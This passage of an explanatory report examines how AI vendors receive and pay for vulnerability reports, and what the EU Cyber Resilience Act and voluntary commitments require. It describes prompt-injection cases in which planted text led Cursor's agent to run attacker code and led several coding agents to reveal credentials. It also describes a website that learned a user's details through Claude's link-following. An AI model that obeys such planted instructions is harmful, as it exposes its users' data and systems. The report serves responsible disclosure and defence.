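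The contrast between 41% and 5% exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, or about 13 companies, and many of the others take no reports of any kind. But the incidents involve only the 48 vendors whose policies mention AI, and the 13 make up about 27% of those. A few large companies also account for many of the incidents. OpenAI alone receives about a fifth of all company mentions, so one change to its rules could matter more than new policies at dozens of small vendors.

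The database's reliance on news coverage may also inflate the 41%. Suppose a content-safety incident is three times as likely as any other kind to enter the database. The corrected share would be

(41/3) / (41/3 + 59) = 19%

Content-safety issues would still make up about a fifth of incidents. If they were ten times as likely as other incidents to be recorded, their share would fall to 6%. Nobody knows the right factor, so the 41% is better evidence that these harms are common than of how common they are. Incident counts also don't measure severity, since one stolen database can hurt more people than a thousand rude replies.

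A bounty may be the wrong way to deal with content harms, even if they are common. A vendor learns little from one more false answer, just as the maker of a spam filter learns little from one missed email. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for reporting content issues, monitoring of how people use the products, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm. They don't ask vendors to put these issues in scope.

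This is a sensible answer for ordinary mistakes, but it works less well for harms that no single user can see. If a hiring tool gives women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men, each applicant sees only her own result, which may look reasonable, so she has nothing to report. An outside researcher could find the pattern by submitting hundreds of matching applications under different names. That takes much more work than pressing a feedback button, and the researcher would need permission for the test and someone at the company who could judge the statistics. Skyscanner's testing guide already covers bias, so a vendor can include this kind of work in a disclosure program without offering to pay for every bad answer.

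## What happens to a report once it is sent?

A vendor's written policy is only a rough guide to what it will do with a report about AI. Cursor fixed a serious prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. Anthropic, Google and GitHub received reports of essentially the same attack but judged them differently, paying between $100 and $1,337. Some vendors have refused a report and later paid for it. Since early 2026, a surge of AI-written reports has led several companies to limit who can report, how often they can report and how much they are paid.

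### One flaw, 19 suppliers

The best-documented early case began in 2021, when Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at Cambridge found that unusual text characters could deceive people and software. One version, Trojan Source, makes source code look harmless to a human reviewer but do something else when it runs. A related attack, Bad Characters, misleads AI language systems such as translators and hate-speech filters. Because Trojan Source affected most programming tools at once, Boucher and Anderson could compare how organizations responded to the same report in *Talking Trojan* (2022).

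Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes sending the report to 13 companies and open-source projects between July 25 and August 4, 2021. Five received reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which often replied within hours but quickly closed many of the reports as harmless. The platforms' staff, though good at recognizing familiar bugs, judged a new kind of flaw badly, partly because they worked from scopes their customers had written. Asking for a review by one of the vendor's own employees usually helped. Some companies with their own channels also stalled or ignored the report until the researchers contacted people they knew there.

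Nine of the 13 had bounty programs. Five paid bounties of $525 to $5,000, totaling $11,232. Two of them had first declined because the report didn't fit their program. Oracle, which maintains the Java language, closed its report as "Not a Bug" and argued that code-review tools should catch the trick. Boucher notes that the makers of those tools could just as easily blame the languages. Even so, most of the affected development teams eventually took some action.

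The suppliers of AI language systems did much less. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge group's blog, the researchers told four of them about Bad Characters. More than two years later, Boucher found that only Google appeared to have changed anything. By then, Google Translate resisted two of the techniques but not a third.

Boucher offers several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent fixes than programmers are, and journalists paid less attention to the AI attack. But the researchers reported the two flaws differently. They assumed that bounty programs wouldn't accept machine-learning flaws, so they wrote informally to contacts at the AI suppliers. An informal message is easier to forget than a numbered report in a queue, and four suppliers are a small sample. The case shows that AI vendors could ignore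 a real flaw for years, but it doesn't show that they ignored it because it concerned AI.

### Coordination and the loss of a bounty

Answering questions from 13 recipients soon became a full-time job for the Trojan Source team. In September 2021 the researchers asked CERT/CC for help, and it accepted the same day. They moved the discussion to VINCE, a shared message board where affected vendors can also talk to one another. CERT/CC brought in more vendors, for a total of 19.

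Boucher found that companies typically don't pay bounties for flaws reported to them through CERT/CC. Researchers who want the money therefore do better to file separately with each bounty program first. This gives vendors that have no bounty program less time to prepare a fix. He recommends that bounty programs reward reports that arrive through shared channels too.

AI flaws now have a similar route. Carnegie Mellon set up an AI security incident response team in 2023, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes its early experience. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* reported that the FLARE-AI reporting system can send reports to VINCE. Specialists from CERT/CC and the AI team review these reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with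 the affected companies. This could help someone like Omar, who found a flaw in an app without knowing whose model it used. It doesn't solve the payment problem, so a researcher with a valuable finding may still prefer to approach vendors one at a time.

### Cursor fixes a flaw its policy didn't mention

In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that planted text could lead Cursor's agent to run an attacker's code on a user's computer, as SecurityWeek reported. Cursor asked for the user's approval before its agent edited certain sensitive settings files, but not before the agent created one. An attacker could exploit that gap with an indirect prompt injection.

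Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9. The flaw's public entry in the CVE catalog, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), is dated August 5, 2025 and rates its severity 8.6 out of 10. The entry places it in two established categories of ordinary software flaws, including operating system command injection.

Few security breaches are clearer than running an attacker's code, and Cursor's engineers could repair the approval step without making the model immune to planted text. This wasn't an isolated case, since Piao and colleagues cite a different Cursor advisory as their example of code execution through prompt injection. Researchers with less dramatic findings can't infer much from these fixes, because a company whose policy doesn't cover such findings might treat a report of a distorted summary quite differently.

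### Three vendors judge the same attack

The $100 that Anthropic paid Aonan Guan was one of three payments for a single method, which Guan developed with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In each case, planted text on GitHub led a coding agent to reveal credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* gives the vendors' responses:

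| Vendor | Judgment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical | $100 |
| Google | Confirmed | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Known architectural limitation | $500 |

Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. It could, and in November Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan, according to The Next Web. GitHub at first dismissed the report it received as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce," then paid in March 2026. Those two reasons seem to conflict, although GitHub may have known about the general weakness without being able to reproduce this particular attack. Guan published the findings in April.

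The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while the one on Copilot required someone to assign the planted text to the agent as a task. A vendor that counts user actions, as Microsoft does, could reasonably rate Copilot's flaw lower. But Guan got past all three extra layers of protection that GitHub had added to its agent, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*, a repost of Guan's own account. These differences don't explain why Anthropic called its flaw critical and paid the least. Anthropic may already have given low priority to tools that run on GitHub Actions, as its current policy does.

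The fixes were also partial. Google added protective instructions to its agent's system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one tool instead of limiting the agent to the few that a security review needs. Guan, who had not attempted a full bypass after the fix, told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text.

### Refusals, reversals and duplicates

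Other vendors besides GitHub have reversed a first refusal. Two of the vendors that paid for the Trojan Source report had first rejected it. Anthropic closed Johann Rehberger's 2025 report on data theft through Claude, classing it as a model safety issue, but later accepted that such flaws were in scope. A first refusal may come from someone who applies the scope rules literally to an unfamiliar kind of flaw, so it is worth asking for a second review.

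Vendors have left other refusals in place. In 2024, for example, Google decided that the Gemini injections HiddenLayer reported were intended behavior, and its later rules are consistent with that decision.

A vendor can also fix a reported flaw without paying for the report. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack in which a website led Claude through a series of links and learned the user's name, home city and employer from which links Claude opened. Anthropic blocked the attack by stopping Claude's web tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. It declined to pay because its own staff had already found the flaw.

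Not paying for duplicate reports is normal, but an outsider cannot check whether Anthropic already had an internal report of the same flaw. The researcher sees only that Anthropic fixed the flaw and did not pay. Anthropic could easily reduce the suspicion this creates by giving the date of its internal report or by publicly thanking the researcher for an independent discovery.

Published cases like these overrepresent disputes. A researcher whose report earns a quick fix and a fair payment has little reason to write an angry article, and journalists have little reason to cover it. Suppose 5% of reports end in a dispute, and a disputed report is ten times as likely to become public as any other. Disputes would then make up

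(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 34%

of the published cases. The public record also favors researchers who kept arguing after a refusal, so it probably exaggerates how often vendors change their minds. Still, the complaints themselves are credible. Earlier research on ordinary bug bounties, which Piao and colleagues review, consistently found researchers frustrated by slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback.

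### Which AI flaws get a CVE number?

Planted text could take over a coding agent through Cursor's flaw and each of the three Guan reported, but only Cursor's received a CVE number. GitHub assigned that number, but The Next Web reported that GitHub, Anthropic and Google neither assigned numbers for the flaws in their own agents nor published advisories.

Security teams use CVE numbers to find out which software they need to update. If a flaw has no CVE number, an automated scanner won't flag the old version of a tool, and a company that keeps running that version may never learn of the problem. This matters most for software that customers install and update themselves. When Anthropic changed Claude's web tool, for example, a CVE number would have helped users less, because they had nothing to install.

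A flaw can receive a CVE entry even if the attack uses prompt injection. Anthropic's Git MCP server, software that connects models to code repositories, has three. Getting an entry seems to depend on whether the vendor can identify a faulty component and a version that fixes it. Cursor could name version 1.3.9, but Anthropic would have had more trouble naming a fixed version of its review agent, since blocking one tool left the agent open to variants of the attack. It could still have told customers which versions lacked the new protection, which would have been more useful to them than saying nothing.

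Researchers don't always need the vendor's agreement to get a CVE number. Several recipients of the Trojan Source report had the authority to issue one, but none did. Boucher's team asked MITRE on October 18, 2021, and received two numbers the same day. Vendors became noticeably more attentive once the numbers appeared in the correspondence. Boucher found this slightly surprising, because MITRE didn't seem to assess whether the flaw was a vulnerability. So a CVE number is weak evidence of how serious a flaw is, though it does make the flaw easier to track.

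### How many reports, and how much money?

Google's total payments for AI reports rose from more than $50,000 at its 2024 review to $430,000 by October 2025 and, most recently, $890,000. The growth rate is approximate because the categories may have changed between these counts. AI reports still account for a small share of Google's bounties. Even if Google had paid the whole $890,000 in 2025, that would be about 5% of the $17 million it paid for all flaws that year.

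OpenAI had rewarded 409 security flaws by March 2026. If each had earned $590.95, the average payment over the preceding three months, the total would be about $242,000, though earlier payments may have been larger or smaller. Many of the 409 were probably ordinary web bugs in OpenAI's products rather than flaws in the AI itself.

These counts also leave out the reports that earned nothing. OpenAI's 409 successful reports would have been about two in five if it received 1,000, but only about one in 50 if it received 20,000. Vendors could publish how many AI reports they receive, reject and fix without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and researchers could then judge whether the work was worth their time.

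### AI-written reports

Researchers increasingly use AI to find flaws and write reports about them, including flaws that don't involve AI. Some of these reports describe attacks that could never happen. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, written by a developer, notes that many assume the attacker has already broken in. One report warned that a web server might expose a password file if someone had placed a link to that file in its public folder. Only the site's owner, or an intruder who already had access, could place the link.

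Invalid reports are almost effortless to write but take considerable work to disprove. Suppose a company receives 100 reports a week, ten of them valid, and needs an hour to check each one. It spends ten hours checking reports for every valid one it finds. If AI triples the number of reports without adding any valid ones, that rises to 30 hours, and the people who sent valid reports wait longer for an answer.

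Low-quality AI-generated reports affected small software projects first. The data transfer tool curl suspended its paid bounty program in January 2026 after what its creator, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports." Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its program in April, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud hoped to reopen the program once it had better filters.

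Microsoft's bounty payments show that AI also helps people find real flaws. In its latest bounty year, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before. It is unlikely to have paid that many people for invalid reports. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft attributed the increase to the growing use of AI in security research. The number of paid researchers rose by 63% and the total by about 18%, so the average per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft also widened the program's scope halfway through the year, which probably accounts for some of the new recipients.

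In August 2026, Apple limited how many reports a researcher can file, and Google revised its prices. GitHub had already tightened its standards in the spring. In *Raising the bar*, it told newer researchers to develop a working proof of concept before submitting and changed how it rewards low-risk findings.

GitHub then split its program in two for reports made from July 27, 2026. It explained in GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) that it wanted to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports and give more attention to researchers with a good record. The public program now pays much less than the new invitation-only one:

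| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for the better rates with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. The public program also requires a minimum "signal," HackerOne's measure of a researcher's record. Researchers below the threshold get up to four initial submissions to establish themselves.

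### Do tighter rules keep out valid reports?

They must keep out some, but GitHub's allowance is better designed than a flat limit, because it distinguishes between careful and careless newcomers. If a share p of someone's reports succeed, independently of one another, the chance that all four initial reports fail is

(1 − p)⁴

That chance is 81% for a person who submits mostly slop and succeeds 5% of the time, but only 6% for a good researcher who succeeds half the time. HackerOne's threshold involves more than a single success, so these figures illustrate the principle and don't predict how many people GitHub will turn away.

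The odds look worse for people who report unfamiliar AI flaws. Boucher's experience suggests that the first reader may dismiss a valid report because it doesn't match a known pattern, and GitHub made a similar mistake when it dismissed Guan's report. If this happens to half of a good researcher's valid reports, the success rate falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance that four reports in a row fail rises from 6% to 32%.

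Requiring working proof creates a similar bias. It filters out reports that assume an existing breach very well, because the people who send them can't demonstrate anything. But a real prompt injection may fail when a triager repeats it only once or twice, so vendors that require proof should run several trials before closing the report.

A newcomer with one discovery may never reach Apple's limit on reports, but a skilled researcher who uses AI to find dozens of real flaws could have to hold some back. Those flaws stay open in the meantime, and an attacker with similar tools may find them. If the limit rose with each valid report, Apple would keep most of the benefit without penalizing its best contributors.

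Lower rewards also discourage people. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw in GitHub now earns $10,000, a third of what an established researcher would receive. GitHub says it can add discretionary bonuses for exceptional work, and most people would still report the flaw for $10,000. The difference matters more for minor findings, where a newcomer might spend a week on an odd behavior in an AI agent and earn $250 if GitHub rates it low severity.

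Vendors can measure how many valid reports their filters reject by having senior staff re-examine a random sample of rejected reports each month, without seeing the first decision. If two of 100 turn out to be valid, the filter is reasonable, but if 15 do, the vendor is missing too many real vulnerabilities to justify the time it saves on low-quality reports. For AI flaws, the reviewers should include someone who works on the model, because a specialist in web bugs could repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

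## Are AI vendors obliged to take reports?

The clearest legal duty on AI vendors to accept outsiders' reports won't start until December 11, 2027. From that date, the European Union will require companies that sell installable software to have a disclosure policy, but the rule won't cover most services that run only online. Sixteen large companies have also promised the US government that they would encourage outside reports, and half of them had published evidence of doing so by the end of 2024.

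Some laws require a company to report attacks or incidents to a government authority, but a company can comply with them without giving researchers an address for their own reports.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Must the vendor take outsiders' reports? | AI-specific flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies that signed | Promised, with no penalty | Includes "unsafe behaviors," but companies can choose a narrower option |
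| UK list of practices, 2023 | Developers of the most capable models | Suggested | Includes jailbreaks, bias and poor performance |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, disclosure rules | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Yes, from December 11, 2027 | Probably only those that threaten security |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reports to authorities | The same companies | No | The same flaws, once attackers exploit them |

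### Promises to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made that July. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the fourth commitment, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors," or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

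The "or" weakens this promise. A company could keep it by adding its chatbot to an ordinary bounty program that pays only for reports of stolen data and excludes every jailbreak.

The original commitments applied only to models more powerful than any model available in July 2023, including GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the threshold was each company's own best model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments.

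### Britain's two kinds of report

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes good practice for a small number of developers of the most capable models. It treats security reports and model reports as separate tasks. Its security chapter suggests that companies let researchers report vulnerabilities and give those researchers a legal safe harbor.

A separate chapter on flaws in models suggests a process that could accept reports of jailbreaks, prompt injection, privacy attacks, data poisoning, unaddressed ways to misuse a model, and behavior that departs from what users intend. It could also accept reports of bias and poor performance, such as a healthcare chatbot that harms patients by giving them false information. This scope is far broader than that of most vendors' policies, few of which accept reports of harmful or false output.

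The chapter on models doesn't repeat the suggestion of a safe harbor. A developer could therefore follow both chapters and still give people who test for jailbreaks less legal protection than people who test a login page.

The government also recognized that companies can't simply copy ordinary bug bounties, because they may not know how to fix a model flaw or be able to define in advance what counts as one. It suggested that publication might not be justified if a flaw would take very long to fix. It recommended that companies publish general lessons from the reports they receive, which would help outsiders even when the details have to stay secret. None of this is binding, and the government describes the document as a point of reference for companies writing their own policies.

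### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on each. Two questions concerned outside reports: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for AI weaknesses, and whether its existing bug bounty included AI systems. The researchers accepted only evidence the companies had published themselves by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

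The companies earned 11 of 32 possible points for outside reporting, an average of 34% and the second lowest score of the eight commitments. But the scoring treats the two options as separate tasks, while the commitment requires only one of them. Google, for example, scored only 50% for adding AI to its existing program, which the commitment allows. Eight companies, half of the total, earned at least one point and so kept the promise if it is taken literally.

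A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty as proof that it had kept the commitment, but they gave the company no credit because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems.

An earlier review on the forum LessWrong, *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, tested whether the channels worked. In February 2024 the reviewer looked for each company's reporting process, submitted test reports and scored each one out of 20. A company could earn 17 points by listing an email address and answering messages. Of the 16 organizations reviewed, only Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia scored higher than 17. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, so the low scores probably reflect the companies' priorities more than any difficulty in running an inbox.

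The two sets of scores broadly agree, with one large exception:

| Score for outside reporting from Wang and colleagues | Companies, with points out of 20 from the LessWrong review | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Microsoft 18, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 | 14.3 |
| 50% | Google 20, Inflection 16, Meta 14, Adobe 6, Amazon 6 | 12.4 |
| 0% | Nvidia 20, Cohere 12, Salesforce 9, IBM 5, Palantir 5, Scale AI 4, Stability AI 1 | 8.0 |

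The LessWrong reviewer gave Nvidia full marks and praised its exceptionally clear contact point for model flaws. Wang and colleagues, who were looking for bounties, gave it no credit. Researchers may care more about the contact point if they want a flaw fixed, or about bounties if they need to earn a living.

Companies handled ordinary security reports better than reports of model flaws, and those that combined the two procedures scored higher. Several vendors give AI reports a separate address, and the higher scores are weak evidence against doing so. A single channel gets more use, so staff are more likely to notice when it breaks. However, well-organized companies may be more likely to combine their channels, which could also explain the scores.

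Several companies have improved since then. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, so it probably now meets both conditions. Nvidia and Apple, which also scored zero, had added AI to their ordinary disclosure policies by August 2025, according to Piao and colleagues. If those policies pay for AI reports, Nvidia and Apple each now meet one condition. These three changes alone would raise the average score from 34% to 44% and the number of companies that kept the promise from eight to ten. OpenAI already had a full score, so its 2026 safety bounty wouldn't change it, though the bounty added more kinds of unsafe behavior to what OpenAI accepts reports on.

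### What the EU will require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure." They must provide a contact address for reports, handle reports from outside the company, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about the flaws they fix. Users must be able to reach the company without relying on an automated tool, so a support chatbot alone isn't enough. A manufacturer must keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

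The act's requirements for handling vulnerabilities don't include a bounty, a safe harbor or a deadline for replying to researchers. A vendor could probably comply with a short policy and an inbox that someone reads, which would still be a large improvement for a company that has no channel.

The act also covers part of Omar's problem, a flaw in an app built on another company's model. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and share any fix it has developed. If the app's maker had built a downloaded model into the app, the maker might have to pass Omar's report on to the model's developer. It is unclear whether a model counts as a component, because the act defines software as computer code and a model's weights are a long list of numbers.

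Products already on the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Vendors update most AI products often, but not every update is a substantial modification. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, an update may qualify if it significantly changes the product's security risks. For example, letting an email assistant send messages would probably qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake in its menu would not.

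### Apps and online services

The act covers software that people download or install, along with any remote processing by the manufacturer that the software needs to work. It generally doesn't cover software that people use only remotely. The Commission's non-binding guidance supports this reading.

If a company offered the same AI assistant on a website and in a phone app, the act would probably not cover the website on its own. It would cover the app and the company's servers that generate its answers, since the app is useless without them. The company could write a policy that covers only the app, but would have little reason to, because most flaws in the model would affect both.

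If the app sends its users' questions to another company's model, the app's maker still needs a disclosure policy, but the act doesn't cover cloud services that someone else designed and developed independently. The model's developer may therefore have no duty to accept a report about the model, even if the model is the part of the app that failed. Another EU law, NIS2, covers the security of cloud services from medium-sized and large companies.

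The act also doesn't cover free open-source software unless its maker earns money from it, for example by using it to sell other services. A company that publishes a model for free might not have to run a reporting channel for it, but a company that builds the model into a paid app would.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and false answers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw in a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat," without mentioning AI. The theft of Maria's emails through a prompt injection should qualify, because the act requires products to protect the confidentiality of data. A hallucination that occurs without an attacker would not qualify.

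Jailbreaks are harder to classify, but the act probably won't force companies to accept most reports of them. A vendor could argue that the act protects data, systems and the availability of services, and that a model explaining how to make a poison has damaged none of these. A researcher could argue that a safety filter is a function of the product and that a jailbreak defeats it, but the vendor's reading seems more natural.

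Depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities." If language models' general tendency to follow planted instructions (prompt injection) counted as such a vulnerability, companies could hardly sell an AI agent in Europe.

The Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarizes it, allows some risk to remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it well enough to meet the requirements. If available measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose. For instance, the maker of an email assistant could require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. A regulator could then judge whether such limits are adequate without demanding a model that never follows planted text.

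### Duties to tell the authorities

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those in older products, to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the vulnerability, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy being available. The deadlines for severe security incidents are similar, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

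This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so a researcher's discovery doesn't trigger it by itself. For example, a vendor doesn't have to report that a researcher stole test emails from her own account, but the reporting deadlines apply if a criminal uses the same method on another user.

The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. A company without a reporting channel may reach that point later, because outsiders who notice an attack can't easily tell the company. The act doesn't require companies to have such a channel until December 2027, although they must report attacks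 before then.

From then on, outsiders will also have the right to report vulnerabilities in covered products directly to ENISA or a national team. The team must inform the manufacturer promptly if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. This gives researchers an alternative when a vendor ignores them, although the authorities may handle companies' mandatory reports first.

The EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If the Cyber Resilience Act also covers such a system, its maker can satisfy these requirements by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's own, which include having a disclosure policy. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU has postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027.

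Other AI laws focus on incidents. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law would normally require a developer to report a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone is hurt.

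### Would the rules reach vendors with no channel?

The voluntary commitments cover few of the 36% of vendors that had no channel in August 2025. Even if all 16 signatories were in the sample, they would make up only 6% of it, and most of the well-known signatories already had channels.

The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to more of these vendors, depending on how many sell installable products in the EU. If a quarter of the 96 vendors without a channel do, 24 would have to open one, and the share of vendors with a channel would rise from 64% to 73%. If half do, it would rise to 82%. Data science and machine learning platforms had the highest share of vendors without a channel, and many such platforms run online, so 73% may be the closer estimate.

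A vendor that opens a channel because of the act could still refuse reports of harmful or biased answers. The White House and UK texts mention such problems, but they apply to only a few leading developers and carry no penalties. EU law could therefore require a small company to have a disclosure policy for its hiring tool, but the company might not be obliged to read a researcher's report that the tool gives women lower scores.
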